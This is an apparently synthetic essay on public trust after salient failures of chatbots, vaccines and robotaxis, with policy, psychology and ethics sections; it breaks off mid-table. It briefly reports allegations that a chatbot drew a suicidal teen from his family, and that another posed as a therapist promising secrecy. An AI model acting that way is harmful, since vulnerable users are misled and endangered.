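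The comparator is also unclear. A person who doesn't talk to a chatbot might talk to a friend, see a therapist or tell nobody. To see how much this matters, take a million people in distress and suppose, purely for illustration, that over some period:

- 100 in 100,000 die if they have no help.
- 50 in 100,000 die if they confide in another person.
- 80 in 100,000 die if they confide in a chatbot instead.

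| Share who would otherwise have had no help | Deaths without chatbots | Deaths if all use chatbots |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 750 | 800 |
| 60% | 800 | 800 |
| 70% | 850 | 800 |

The same chatbot raises total deaths by 50 in the first row and lowers them by 50 in the last. In the middle row the total stays the same, but the chatbot has saved 120 people who had no one to turn to and caused the deaths of 120 who would otherwise have turned to someone. That would transfer risk from one group to another, as Dengvaxia did.

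Nobody has measured that share, but many people clearly have no help. Nearly three-quarters of the people who used Therabot were receiving no other treatment. Kuta and colleagues cite estimates that fewer than half of adults with mental illness get any treatment, even in rich countries, and that waiting times average more than three months. But the Raines allege that ChatGPT drew their son away from his family. If so, the chatbot should be compared with a parent in his case.

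Therabot's results can't supply the missing count of benefits from general chatbots. The trial's participants were screened adults, and they used a chatbot that researchers had built for therapy and were monitoring. Someone using a general chatbot has no research team to intervene, and may be a child or in the middle of a psychotic episode. The trial also measured symptoms, not suicides. Fewer symptoms might mean fewer suicides, but a chatbot could make most users feel slightly better and still seriously harm a few.

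### Data that would allow the comparison

No ordinary trial could directly measure the effect of chatbots on suicide deaths. About 49,000 Americans died by suicide in 2023, roughly 15 per 100,000. To have an 80% chance of detecting a 20% change in that rate, a trial would have to follow about 2.4 million people in each group for a year. If the participants had ten times the average risk, it would still need about 240,000 in each group.

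Researchers could get an answer sooner by studying suicide attempts and hospital visits for self-harm, which are far more common than deaths. Clinics could offer a supervised chatbot to a random half of the people on their waiting lists. Everyone would keep their place in the queue, and researchers would compare the chatbot with the real alternative, waiting without help.

For general chatbots, the companies have most of the necessary information. They could release a new safeguard to a randomly chosen group of consenting users first, then compare that group's hospital records with those of users who got it later. This would measure the value of the safeguard but not of the chatbot as a whole. Researchers could also survey people in distress about whom they would have turned to otherwise, which would help fill in the first column of the table above.

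A case-control study of suicide attempts, like the one on RotaShield and bowel obstructions, would be cheaper but harder to interpret. People may turn to a chatbot because they are already suicidal, whereas a bowel obstruction was not a reason to give an infant RotaShield. The study would then find a link between chatbot use and suicide attempts even if chatbots were harmless. Checking whether a person's risk rises after heavy use begins would help only partly, because a worsening illness could cause both the heavy use and the higher risk.

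### Company limits, state laws and federal inquiries

Companies and lawmakers have acted without these data. In November 2025, Character.AI barred people under 18 from open-ended conversations with its characters. OpenAI had announced in September that it would strengthen protections for teenagers and let users add trusted contacts. Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (2025) reports that the company also began routing some conversations with signs of acute distress to models that apply its safety rules more consistently. OpenAI later introduced summaries that carry safety-related context between conversations, so that a user's mention of suicide in one chat can inform responses in another.

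State laws take two approaches. New York and California regulate companion chatbots, which are designed to hold humanlike, continuing relationships with users:

- New York's law, in force since November 2025, requires operators to have a procedure for detecting suicidal thoughts and referring users to crisis services. They must also remind users at least every three hours of continued use that they are not talking to a human.
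- California's law took effect in January 2026. It likewise requires a procedure for handling suicidal users, and reminders every three hours for those the operator knows are minors. People injured by a violation can sue. From July 2027 operators must report each year how many times they referred users to crisis services.

California's reports will contain some of the first such figures that the law requires companies to produce. But they will count referrals, and the Raine case shows how little we can learn from that count about what happened to the user.

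Illinois took the second approach in August 2025 and barred AI from providing therapy, except as support for a licensed professional. Such a rule could keep a product like Therabot off the market even if it had good trial results, while a general chatbot that nobody advertises as therapy keeps having similar conversations.

Federal regulators have the same difficulty with products that don't claim to be treatments. The FDA reviews software that its maker intends for diagnosing or treating disease. When its outside advisers met in November 2025 to discuss what evidence a generative AI therapy device should need, the agency had not authorised any. ChatGPT is sold as a general assistant, so OpenAI never had to run a trial like RotaTeq's before hundreds of millions of people began using it, and no equivalent of the vaccine reporting system collects suspected injuries. The Federal Trade Commission,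 which polices unfair business practices, began an inquiry in September 2025 and ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Character.AI and Meta, to explain how they measure and limit harm to children.

### Character.AI's bankruptcy and sale

Character.AI filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026 and put its assets up for sale, according to its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026). The first bidder, Smirks and Pangs Acquisition, was founded the day before Character.AI selected it. *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that the bidder offered $10 million and that a judge made Character.AI reveal the bidder's backer, the investment firm Octave Advisors.

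Forty-two attorneys general tried to block Character.AI's bankruptcy sale because it included users' conversations. They counted more than 21 million American accounts, 2.1 million of which belonged to minors. Jones (2026), in *Character.AI's December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids' Data*, quotes one of the company's chatbots that posed as a therapist and promised a tester that anything shared would stay "just between you and me". Jones wants the court to pause the sale until it knows whether the company had a legal right to collect the data it used to train its models.

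Smirks and Pangs won the auction in early December with $24.7 million in cash, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026). Character.AI valued the bid at more than $32 million in its announcement and said that minors' accounts and data will not go to the buyer. The court still has to approve the sale.

If it does, the app will continue under a new owner. The bankruptcy doesn't suspend the service, and no regulator has decided that it is too dangerous to run. But the bankruptcy may leave little money for people with claims against the old company, and people harmed by a chatbot have no equivalent of the vaccine compensation fund.

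### Whether restrictions take help away

Nicholas Jacobson, the senior researcher on the Therabot trial, estimates that the United States has 1,600 patients with depression or anxiety for every available provider. Restricting chatbots will not ease that shortage. Some people also find software easier to talk to because they don't expect it to judge them. If a chatbot refuses to discuss suicide, or a company shuts out everyone under 18, some users may tell nobody about their suicidal thoughts.

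Some teenagers who can't use a large company's app may switch to a smaller one built on the same model through its API, where Cantor and colleagues found weaker protection. Restricting only the best-known apps could therefore increase the harm the restrictions are meant to prevent.

Supporters of restrictions can reply that a need for help is not evidence that chatbots meet it. A lonely person may be better off with no chatbot than with one that encourages a delusion or discourages them from calling a relative. This reply is strongest for children, because several of the most serious allegations concern minors, and the Therabot and ChatGPT trials, which enrolled only adults, provide no evidence that minors benefit. It is weaker for adults with mild depression, for whom the trials suggest some benefit.

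Companies can also deploy chatbots with human supervision. *User Experience and Early Clinical Outcomes of a Mental Wellness Chatbot* describes a pilot in which 8% of participants set off an automatic safety alert. Staff reviewed every alert within two hours, and none of those participants needed further contact under the study's rules. Doing the same for ChatGPT would require about 5,000 full-time reviewers if they spent ten minutes on each of the 1.2 million people OpenAI's system flags in a week. Many of the alerts would be false, and users would have to accept that a stranger might read their most private conversations. Some users might then stop mentioning suicide to the chatbot, so a trial of human review would need to measure what happens to them too.

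## Why one failure can outweigh a safety record

Chatbots have stayed in use although nobody knows whether they do more good than harm, while doctors stopped giving RotaShield although trials had shown that it kept infants out of hospital. The size of the measured benefit clearly doesn't decide which technologies survive a salient failure. The table compares nine cases on that and five other features:

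| Case | Victims predictable? | Alternative? | Risk disclosed? | Earlier fix failed? | Benefit measured? | No-fault compensation? | Use continued? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RotaShield | No | Oral rehydration | Yes, as a possibility | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Dengvaxia in the Philippines | Mostly, by blood test | Testing first, but slow | Not to parents | Partly (age limit) | Yes | No | No |
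| Polio drops in the US | No | Injection | Yes | No | Yes | From 1988 | Yes, until 2000 |
| Airbags | Partly (children, short drivers) | Back seat, weaker airbags | Yes | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Johnson & Johnson vaccine | Partly (women under 50) | Two other vaccines | Yes | No | Yes | Limited | Yes, but briefly |
| Guidant defibrillators | No | Corrected model | Not for three years | No | Yes | No | Mostly, in existing patients |
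| Cruise | No | Human drivers | Incompletely | No | No | No | No |
| Waymo on freeways | Partly (road workers) | Human drivers | Yes | Yes | No | No | Only on city streets |
| General chatbots | Partly (minors, people in crisis) | Varies by user | Partly | Unclear | No | No | Yes |

In three of the four cases where use stopped, people had learned that a danger was not disclosed or that an earlier fix had failed. The exception was RotaShield, whose package insert listed bowel obstruction from the start. Guidant hid its defect for years, but most of its devices stayed in place because removing them required surgery.

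Compensation explains little of the difference, because the same American scheme covered RotaShield and the polio drops, but the outcomes were opposite. Having a good alternative seems to affect when a product is withdrawn, as it did with the polio drops and the Johnson & Johnson vaccine. The table also leaves out how many people already relied on the technology. RotaShield had reached few infants and Cruise's cars had driven only five million miles, while hundreds of millions of people were using ChatGPT when the first lawsuits arrived.

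Nine cases can't prove any of this. They were chosen because their failures were conspicuous, so technologies that failed quietly are missing, and entries such as "partly" leave room for judgment. Chance could also easily produce a pattern. If all six features were coin tosses, there would still be about a 70% chance that at least one of them matched the outcome, or its opposite, in seven or more of the nine cases. Experiments are better evidence about causes because researchers can change one feature and keep the rest the same.

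### How safe people say a driverless car must be

In *How safe is safe enough?* (2021), Shariff, Bonnefon and Rahwan ran three studies with 4,566 Americans. In the first, 1,745 people said how much safer than the average human a driver would have to be before they would accept a ride. Half answered about a self-driving car and half about an Uber or Lyft driver with a known safety record. Only 11% would ride in a self-driving car that was 10% safer than average, the level at which RAND's model favoured release.

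The same people estimated what share of accidents would disappear if everyone drove as they did, and the median answer was 66%. People who rated their own driving more highly also demanded a safer car.

Most drivers can be safer than average, so that figure of 66% isn't necessarily conceit. Suppose the worst tenth of drivers cause half of all accidents. The other nine-tenths then have an accident rate 44% below average. It would be sensible for them to refuse a car that is only 10% safer than average, because switching to it would increase their own risk.

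The second study avoids the problem because respondents ranked themselves against other drivers, and only half of all drivers can be safer than the median driver. The median respondent claimed to be safer than 76% of American drivers, which means that many people do overrate themselves.

In their third study, Shariff and colleagues tested whether overconfidence caused the high demands. They told half of the 1,925 participants that most people think they are better than average at things like driving. Those participants then ranked themselves at about the 61st percentile, compared with the 73rd for the other half. They also demanded less from a human driver, but their demands of a self-driving car did not measurably change, so something other than overconfidence must sustain much of that demand.

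Across the whole study, people on average wanted a self-driving car to be safer than 79% of drivers, but a human driver to be safer than only 68%. The rides were imaginary, and Shariff and colleagues warn that real customers may behave differently.

### Watching an algorithm make mistakes

The best-known explanation for the gap between machines and people is algorithm aversion, a reluctance to rely on an algorithm even when it outperforms a human. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015), in *Algorithm Aversion*, tested it in five studies with 2,367 participants. In the first, 361 people used facts from business students' applications to forecast how well the students had done. A statistical model made forecasts from the same facts. Participants then chose whether their own forecasts or the model's would determine a cash bonus.

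Before choosing, some participants saw 15 of the model's forecasts alongside the true results, some saw the results of their own forecasts, some saw both and some saw neither. The model's forecasts were off by about 23 percentile points on average, compared with 27 for the humans' forecasts. Yet people who had seen the model's results were less likely to bet on it, even if they had also seen that it was more accurate than they were. Their average confidence in the model was about 2.5 on a five-point scale, compared with 3.0 among people who had seen no results. Seeing their own larger errors did not significantly lower participants' confidence in themselves.

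Losing some confidence in the model was reasonable, since the researchers had described it as sophisticated and an average miss of 23 percentile points isn't impressive. Choosing the human instead was a mistake because the human was less accurate.

Dietvorst and colleagues found the same effect in a study of airline traffic forecasts, where people made nearly twice as much error as the model. They ran the study with 410 people and repeated it with 1,036. Among participants who had seen the model outperform people, the drop in preference for the model was statistically significant only in the larger study.

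Later work suggests the aversion is smaller and depends more on circumstances. Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela (2025), in *Not all AI is created equal*, combined 440 results from 76,142 people. On average, reactions to AI were 0.21 standard deviations less favourable, so a typical reaction to AI ranked below about 58% of reactions to the alternative. The effect was smaller in more realistic studies and close to zero in the most recent ones, but it was stronger in transport and public safety, where a failure can kill a bystander.

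A second large review, of 163 studies, found that people prefer AI when they think it is more capable than a human and the task doesn't require personal treatment. MIT's *How we really judge AI* (2025) gives fraud detection as an example of a task where people favour AI, and therapy as one where they resist it. Robots got the worst reactions in the first review, but better reactions than disembodied algorithms in the second.

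People can also trust AI too much. In *Human Trust in AI*, Irlenbusch (2026) reviews economic experiments since 2020 and finds both that people underuse helpful systems and that they rely too much on deficient ones. Many people also confide in chatbots, which is hard to explain if the public is simply hostile to machines.

### Anger at safety devices that cause harm

People accept vaccines, airbags and defibrillators for protection, which is not true of a forecasting model. Jonathan Koehler and Andrew Gershoff use the term "betrayal aversion" for the special dislike of being harmed by such a protective product. In experiments that Shariff and colleagues summarise, participants awarded fire victims more punitive damages when a smoke alarm had started the fire than when a refrigerator had.

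Participants would also give up protection to avoid betrayal. They preferred a vaccine with a 2% chance of not working to one with a 1% chance of not working and a 0.01% chance of causing harm. Anyone who makes that choice treats a harm from the vaccine as at least 100 times as bad as a failure to protect. This may be partly sensible, because an unprotected person may never catch the disease. ABA Journal's *‘Betrayal Effect’ Leads Consumers to Reject Safer Products, Law Prof Finds* describes a similar choice between two cars, in which most people avoided the more protective airbag because it carried a tiny risk of killing them.

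The reaction varies between people. In March 2021, a month before the Johnson & Johnson pause, researchers asked 888 Americans to make hypothetical vaccine choices. *Vaccine Hesitancy and Betrayal Aversion* (2022) reports that over a third were betrayal-averse, and that betrayal aversion lowered vaccine acceptance by 8% to 26%.

People's willingness to take the safer option also depends on how the choice is posed. Koehler and Gershoff ran five studies for *Safety First?* and found that this willingness increased when they added pleasant imagery, displayed the risks visually, or asked people to choose for someone else.

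Betrayal aversion may be a particular problem for robotaxi companies, which advertise their cars as lifesavers. Shariff and colleagues suggest that promises of safety can worsen the reaction to a crash and that companies might do better to talk about convenience. That would suit the companies, but the safety record is the main public reason for allowing the cars, so regulators can't avoid discussing it.

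### Blame for machines and for people

Courts will decide how much money many failures cost, and judges seem to share some of the public's reactions. For *Judging Autonomous Vehicles*, Rachlinski and Wistrich (2022) gave short written cases to 967 judges, mostly at training conferences. In each case, a taxi hit a pedestrian because glare from a mirrored building had fooled either a human driver or a driverless car's sensors. The judges read that the two kinds of car had similar accident rates.

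| | Self-driving taxi | Human-driven taxi |
|---|---|---|
| Average share of fault given to the taxi | 52% | 43% |
| Judges who gave the taxi at least half the fault | 67% | 51% |
| Average award for pain and suffering | $330,000 | $256,000 |
| Median award | $100,000 | $100,000 |

The rows on fault come from 531 judges who read that the pedestrian was jaywalking and glancing at a phone. Under the rules they applied, she would receive nothing if she bore more than half the blame, so the difference would determine whether many such victims received any compensation.

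A judge could defend that difference because a company can test its sensors against glare in advance and correct a whole fleet, which nobody can do for human eyes. The difference in awards is harder to defend, because the 436 judges in that study read about identical injuries and only had to decide how much to award for the pain. But the evidence for it is also weaker, since the medians were the same, the gap in the averages came largely from a few very high awards, and 22% of the judges gave no figure.

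Judges showed gender prejudice as well as prejudice against machines. They gave 47% of the fault to a human driver called Bonnie and 39% to one called Brad, and Bonnie's share was statistically indistinguishable from the driverless car's.

The extra blame extends beyond crashes caused by a perception error. In *Should AI be allowed to break the law?*, Zhang, Marcinkiewicz and colleagues described human drivers and automated cars breaking a traffic rule to avoid danger or keep traffic moving. Across three experiments, people blamed automated cars more than human drivers for the same illegal manoeuvre, and trusted them less. When the manoeuvre was legal, the difference depended on how urgent the situation was.

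People may blame a machine less when a human shares control. Awad, Levine and colleagues (2020) described crashes in which one driver made a fatal error and a second, able to take over, failed to correct it. On a 100-point scale, participants rated the machine's blame at about 60 when it drove with a human backup and 76 when it made the same error driving alone. When both the human and the machine had erred, participants blamed the human more.

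The evidence conflicts on whom people blame when a car that a human must supervise fails. *People Blame a Vehicle's Automated System More Than Its Driver*, from the Society for Risk Analysis, reports that people blamed the automation and its maker more. If Awad and colleagues' finding that people blame the driver more carries over to medicine, much of the anger at a missed cancer may be directed at the radiologist who signed off on the AI-assisted mammogram, whereas a robotaxi has no driver to blame.

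### Distrust that spreads to other systems

One person's bad driving does little harm to other drivers' reputations, but one AI system's failure seems to hurt the reputation of other AI systems more. *Algorithmic Transference* (Longoni, Cian and Kyung, 2023) reports 13 preregistered studies, with 3,724 participants, on government use of AI in areas such as benefits and law enforcement. When an algorithm failed, people drew wider conclusions about other algorithms than they drew about other officials when a person failed. The paper's explanation is that people see AI systems as more alike than humans are.

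Two later papers report similar results. *The AI Double Standard* (2024) reports that an immoral act by one chatbot worsened people's moral view of chatbots in general. A human assistant's immoral act also harmed the reputation of other human assistants, but the paper concludes from its two experiments that people judge AIs more harshly as a group. *Once One Fails, All Are Suspect* (2026) found in four experiments that people generalise more broadly from AI errors than from human ones, apparently because they think AI is inflexible and can't learn from its mistakes.

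Whether one system's failure is good evidence about another depends on what the two share. Every Waymo may run the same software, so a passenger can reasonably judge one car by another. An app built on a rival's chatbot model may also inherit that model's faults. But the mapping error that helped keep a Cruise car moving in 2023 was poor evidence about Waymo's maps.

In *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence*, Everett, Claessens and colleagues (2026) stress that trust in AI differs from one system to another. Events since 2023 partly support this, as Waymo's service kept growing after Cruise's collapsed. Confidence in Pfizer's and Moderna's vaccines also largely survived the Johnson & Johnson pause. Experiments that measure opinions minutes after someone reads about a failure may overstate how far and how long distrust spreads.

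### People who have ridden in robotaxis

People who have ridden in driverless cars are much more comfortable with them than people who haven't. In a February 2026 Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 adults, 40% of those who had ridden in one would be extremely or very comfortable doing so, compared with 5% of those who had not (Bishop, 2026, *5% of Americans say they've ridden in a driverless car*). Of all adults, 71% would be uncomfortable. An earlier industry survey, JD Power's *Skepticism to Advocacy* (2024), found that 76% of riders had confidence in fully automated cars, 56 percentage points more than among people who had never ridden in one.

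But people who already trusted the cars were more likely to get into one, so these gaps don't measure the effect of a ride. The Pew sample also included only about 250 riders. Offering free rides to a random half of a group of sceptics, then surveying all of them, would measure that effect much better.

Living where robotaxis operate may also make people more accepting of them. Kothari's *Americans Are Warming Up To Robotaxis* cites a survey of more than 3,000 consumers in which 52% of those in Waymo's service areas thought robotaxis should be legal, compared with 34% elsewhere. Even in those areas, 70% of parents would not let their children ride in one.

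In Los Angeles, familiarity with driverless cars may have done little to change beliefs about crashes. Only 9% of county residents considered driverless cars safe from accidents, the lowest figure for any form of transport, in the University of Southern California's LABarometer survey of 1,280 people between February and May 2026. The figure was 12% for Uber and Lyft, which was not significantly different, and 27% for private cars. By then, Waymo was reporting far fewer injury crashes than human drivers in the same city. Residents did feel safer from harassment or crime in a driverless car than in an Uber or Lyft. All of these surveys predate California's freeway ban, so they don't measure riders' reactions to it.

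### Dread and signals of wider danger

The psychologist Paul Slovic offered an explanation that applies to vaccines and reactors as well as AI. From the 1970s, he and his colleagues asked people to rate dozens of hazards, from bicycles to nuclear power, on many characteristics. These characteristics fell into two clusters. One, which he called dread, included lack of control, catastrophic potential and fatal consequences. The other concerned how new, unobservable or poorly understood a hazard was. Lay people's risk ratings followed dread closely, while experts' ratings were closer to expected deaths.

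By these measures, a driverless car is likely to alarm people. The passenger can't steer it, few people understand how it works, and most have never been in one. Ordinary cars kill far more people, but their dangers are familiar and their drivers feel in control.

In 1987 Slovic added that people treat some accidents as signals of worse to come. A train wreck can kill many people without much changing how the public views trains, because people understand railways and expect an occasional wreck. A small accident in an unfamiliar technology can have enormous consequences if people see it as such a signal. His leading example was the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, which killed nobody at the time but led to stricter rules, higher costs and lasting opposition to nuclear power.

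How much a failure reveals about a system doesn't depend on how many people it hurts. Cruise's car injured one pedestrian, but its behaviour after the impact suggested that the software could not recognise a person under the car. Waymo's November incidents injured nobody, but they suggested that its cars still could not recognise a closed lane after a recall meant to fix that problem.

People also differ in how readily they see a warning. In *Latent Profiles of AI Risk Perception*, Rafe, Baitullah and Das (2026) sorted 5,255 Americans into four groups by their answers about AI, and 29% fell into the group they call "Extreme Alarm". People who worried more about AI generally also saw greater dangers on the road, such as speeding and drunk driving. But their views on whether AI drives better than people depended more on trust than on worry. Crash statistics may therefore do little to persuade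 people who distrust the company that published them.

### Bias or good sense

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein has argued that people judge such cases by moral rules of thumb, which usually work but sometimes lead to bad decisions. The rule "punish betrayals of trust" is useful for dealing with a dishonest friend, but applying it to an airbag can lead someone to choose the car in which they are more likely to die.

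Koehler and Gershoff (2005), in *Betrayal aversion is reasonable*, accept that people use these rules but disagree about when the rules lead to mistakes. They think it may be reasonable to avoid the possibility of betrayal by a safety product. One possible reason is that people care about being able to rely on the things that protect them, as well as about their chance of injury. Slovic and his colleagues made the related point in 1982 that a summary of deaths leaves out whether people chose the risk, whether they can control it, and whether those who bear it also get the benefits.

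Some of the experimental results are hard to justify. Pleasant imagery doesn't make an airbag more reliable, and an injury doesn't hurt more because software caused it. The researchers in those experiments also stated the risks, so participants had no reason to treat a failure as evidence of hidden danger.

Outside the laboratory, people don't know the true risks. A regulator assessing the Cruise crash had a short record, much of it from the company, and had to decide what the failure implied about the rest of the fleet. With so little evidence, a strong reaction to one event can reflect a correct inference. Whether people are also morally entitled to care about how a harm comes about is a separate question for the ethics of harming some people to save others.

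### How much one failure should change a belief

Bayes' theorem shows how much one failure should change an observer's beliefs about a system. Suppose the observer thinks there is a 10% chance that the system has a widespread flaw. A particular shocking failure has a 50% chance of happening in the first year if the flaw exists, and a 2% chance if it doesn't. If the failure happens that year, the observer should raise the estimated chance of a widespread flaw from 10% to about 74%.

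Imagine 1,000 such systems. Of the 100 with the flaw, 50 have the failure. Of the 900 without it, 18 do. So 50 of the 68 systems that fail are flawed, which is about 74%:

P(flaw | failure) = (0.1 × 0.5) / (0.1 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.02) ≈ 0.74

One event has raised the observer's belief from 10% to 74%, and nothing about that is irrational. The failure is 25 times as likely in a flawed system as in a sound one, and a strong reaction is correct whenever that ratio is large. Small changes in the assumptions matter a great deal, however:

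| Assumption changed | Chance of a flaw after the failure |
|---|---|
| None | 74% |
| A long, trustworthy record lowers the starting belief to 1% | 20% |
| Evidence of concealment raises the starting belief to 30% | 91% |
| Sound systems have the failure with probability 0.2, not 0.02 | 22% |
| The observer counts the same failure twice | 99% |
| The fleet is 100 times as large, and the observer knows only that at least one failure occurred | 11% |

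The third row may help explain why disclosure mattered so much in the Cruise case. A company's good record keeps the starting belief low only if people trust the record. Once they learn the company has withheld information, the same crash is more alarming.

People often misjudge how likely a sound AI system is to fail in a particular way because they imagine a human in its place. A human driver who kept going with someone under the car would probably be dangerous in every other respect, but software can fail at something easy and still be excellent at most of its job. Marginal Revolution's *How badly do humans misjudge AIs?* (2024) reproduces the abstract of a study that found this error in laboratory experiments. People inferred too much from an AI's failures on tasks that humans find easy and from its successes on tasks that humans find hard.

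News coverage causes another error. A person who sees ten videos of one crash may feel that the evidence keeps growing, even though they have learned about only one crash. A large enough fleet will also eventually produce something shocking even if the system is sound, as in the table's last row, where the observer has ignored how many chances the failure had to occur. Exactly one failure across those 100 fleets' worth of driving would almost rule out the flaw, because a flawed system should have produced about 50.

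This objection doesn't rescue Waymo's freeway record, because California's officials were reacting to repeated incidents and not to one freak event.

A high probability of a flaw doesn't by itself justify a suspension. Waymo's school-bus fault affected the whole fleet, yet the cars had far fewer injury crashes than human drivers. The decision also depends on how much harm the flaw could do, how quickly the company can fix it, and what people would use in the meantime.

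### What regulators are blamed for

Officials have their own reasons to react strongly to one failure. If a product kills someone, the victim can be identified and the death traced to the official who approved it. People who die because a regulator delayed a life-saving product look like ordinary victims of disease or traffic. An official who wants to avoid blame will therefore tend to delay, even when delay leads to more deaths.

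*Who is to blame for crashes involving autonomous vehicles?* asked 396 people to divide blame for crashes between vehicles and pedestrians. When the car was fully autonomous, they gave little blame to its user and a great deal to the manufacturer and the government. They also blamed the government more when the crash was severe. The study did not measure how much people blame the government for a death that earlier approval would have prevented, so it can't show whether they blame it more for deaths in crashes than for deaths caused by delay.

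The vaccine cases fit the theory. Janette Garin, the former Philippine health secretary, still faces homicide charges over Dengvaxia, although the campaign probably prevented far more severe illness than it caused. No comparable prosecution followed the withdrawal of RotaShield, which may have led to far more deaths in poor countries.

But officials don't always choose the course that is safer for themselves. American regulators kept airbags compulsory while airbags were killing children, and CDC's advisers voted to bring back the Johnson & Johnson vaccine ten days after the pause. California let Waymo stay on city streets. Koehler and Gershoff found that betrayal aversion is weaker when people choose for others. If that also holds for officials, choosing for other people may even help.

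Delaying a technology can also draw blame when the people harmed by the delay know who they are. In October 1988, AIDS activists protested outside the FDA's headquarters to demand faster access to experimental drugs. People with AIDS knew they were ill and often knew which drug they were waiting for. Someone who will die in a car crash next year doesn't know that a robotaxi might have prevented it, so they have no reason to protest.

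## Whether saving more people justifies harming different ones

The technology described earlier cuts yearly deaths from 100 to 30. It saves 75 people, but 5 of the 30 who die would have lived without it. If the families of those 5 ask why this had to happen, officials could truthfully reply that total deaths fell by 70, but the people who benefited were others.

A consequentialist, who judges a choice only by its results, would defend the reply. Refusing the technology would protect those 5 people but leave 75 others to die, who each have as much to lose. The 75 are harder to picture because nobody can name them.

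Being unknown doesn't obviously weaken a person's claim. Hansson (2004), in *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*, imagines three chemicals, each of which gives cancer to 5 of every 1,000 people exposed. The first causes a liver cancer that almost nobody else gets, so doctors can identify all five victims. The second raises leukaemia cases from 10 to 15, and nobody can tell which five are the extra ones. The third raises lung cancer cases from 100 to 105, an increase too small to distinguish from chance. Governments often give much lower priority to victims they can't identify, but the suffering is the same, and Hansson thinks the difference in priority is hard to defend.

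Counting only the net total ignores how many new people are killed. In *The Ethics of Saving Lives With Autonomous Cars Are Far Murkier*, the philosopher Patrick Lin (2013) supposes that self-driving cars save all 32,000 people who would have died on American roads in a year but kill 31,000 others. The net gain is 1,000 lives, the same as if the cars had saved 1,000 people and killed nobody new, yet most people would hesitate over the first outcome and welcome the second. Requiring two or three people saved for each new victim would rule out Lin's case, but he points out that any such ratio is arbitrary.

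Lin still thinks the cars are defensible. Today's crash victims are mostly arbitrary and unpredictable, so there is no reason why they should die rather than someone else, and nobody has a right never to be in an accident. This defence fails if the new victims are less arbitrary, for example if they are mostly night-time road workers.

### Taurek's coin

Some philosophers deny that the number of people saved matters at all. In *Should the Numbers Count?*, Taurek (1977) imagines having a drug that six people need to survive. David needs all of it, and each of the others needs only a fifth. Taurek would toss a coin to give all six the same chance, and would do so even if the choice were between one person and 50. Most people would save the five because they think five deaths are worse than one. Taurek has David ask, "Worse for whom?" He argues that none of the five loses more because four others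 die too, so nobody suffers a loss five times as great as David's.

Taurek argues in part that David could permissibly keep the drug if he owned it, so an outsider may make the same choice for him. *Innumerate Ethics* (Parfit, 1978) examines a similar argument about someone who would rather save his own arm than a stranger's life. Parfit asks whether that person differs from an outsider making the same choice. One obvious difference is that the outsider would not lose an arm. A regulator is in the outsider's position, and so has less excuse for letting the larger group die.

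Taurek allows an exception that is more useful here. A volcano threatens an island with many people at the north end and a few in the south, and there is only one rescue ship. Taurek accepts that the captain may have a duty to go north if the islanders share the ship and could all have agreed beforehand to save as many people as possible. Islanders who didn't know where they would be would agree, because the policy gives each of them the best chance of being saved. In the drug case, six people who didn't know which of them would need the full dose would each have a five in six chance of living if the owner saved the larger group, but only a one in two chance if the owner flipped a coin.

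But if most islanders live permanently in the north, the southerners know they will lose. Taurek thinks they could reasonably hold out for a fairer policy, for a smaller contribution to the ship, or for some benefit elsewhere. So even he could accept a technology that cuts deaths from 100 to 30 if nobody knows who the 5 will be. He would not expect road workers to accept it on those grounds if they already knew who the 5 would be.

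### Causing deaths and failing to prevent them

All six people in Taurek's drug example are already dying, whereas the five new victims would have lived if the technology hadn't killed them. Many philosophers think that causing a death is worse than failing to prevent one, which is why a surgeon may not kill a healthy person to give five patients the organs they need. On this view, saving 75 people doesn't automatically justify killing five others.

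The distinction between causing deaths and failing to prevent them matters more for vaccines than for cars. Rotavirus kills children whether or not anyone acts, so a health department that withholds a vaccine fails to prevent deaths, while one that provides it may cause some. But a state that keeps robotaxis off its roads still licenses human drivers, who also kill people, so either way it permits some vehicles that will cause deaths. This reasoning doesn't apply to a robotaxi company, because its own cars cause the new deaths and it isn't responsible for human drivers.

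The distinction can't support an absolute ban on endangering others. Hansson notes that anyone who drives through a town slightly raises the residents' risk of death, and that forbidding this would make society impossible. The right not to be endangered might apply only above some probability of harm, but Hansson cites Robert Nozick's objection that people who think stealing even a penny violates someone's rights have no principled way to choose that threshold.

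It makes more sense to give extra weight to deaths that the technology causes. In the 100-to-30 example, each of the 5 deaths would have to count for more than 15 unprevented ones to outweigh the 75 people saved. In Lin's extreme case, an extra weight of just over 3% would be enough to justify rejecting the cars. This may explain why his example is more troubling than the original one.

### Justifying a policy to each person

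The philosopher T. M. Scanlon developed contractualism, a theory under which an act is right only if people can justify it to everyone it affects. Rüger (2018), in *On Ex Ante Contractualism*, explains that each person may object for their own reasons, but people may not combine their objections. A contractualist choosing between saving Ann's life and sparing a million people a headache would save Ann, because her complaint is stronger than any one of theirs.

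When nobody knows who will be harmed, contractualists disagree about what counts as a person's complaint. *Ex ante* contractualists look at each person's chances before the decision, while *ex post* contractualists look at what will happen to people, even if nobody can yet name them. Scanlon originally held the *ex post* view but later changed his position, crediting an early version of Frick (2015), *Contractualism and social risk*.

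One of Frick's examples, which Rüger sets out, concerns a million children with a fatal virus and three possible vaccines:

- **Certain survival:** every child lives, but the virus paralyses one leg.
- **Equal gamble:** each child has a 99.9% chance of full health and a 0.1% chance of death.
- **Known victims:** 999,000 children recover fully, and 1,000 whom doctors can already identify die.

Someone who judges by outcomes would choose certain survival, because around 1,000 children would die with either of the other vaccines and death is worse than a paralysed leg. Frick thinks this is a mistake. Suppose full health is worth 10, life with a paralysed leg 8 and death 0. The equal gamble is worth 0.999 × 10 = 9.99 to each child, so anyone choosing for a single child would take it. Someone who chose it for all the children could tell every family afterwards that they had done what was best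 for that family's child. Frick ranks the vaccine with known victims last because no one could say this to the victims' families.

The same reasoning separates two technologies that both reduce deaths from 100 to 30. Take a million people, 10,000 of whom are night-time road workers, and suppose everyone starts with the same risk:

| | No technology | Risk falls for everyone | Risk rises for workers |
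|---|---|---|---|
| Each worker's risk, per million | 100 | 30 | 600 |
| Everyone else's risk, per million | 100 | 30 | about 24 |
| Expected deaths among workers | 1 | 0.3 | 6 |
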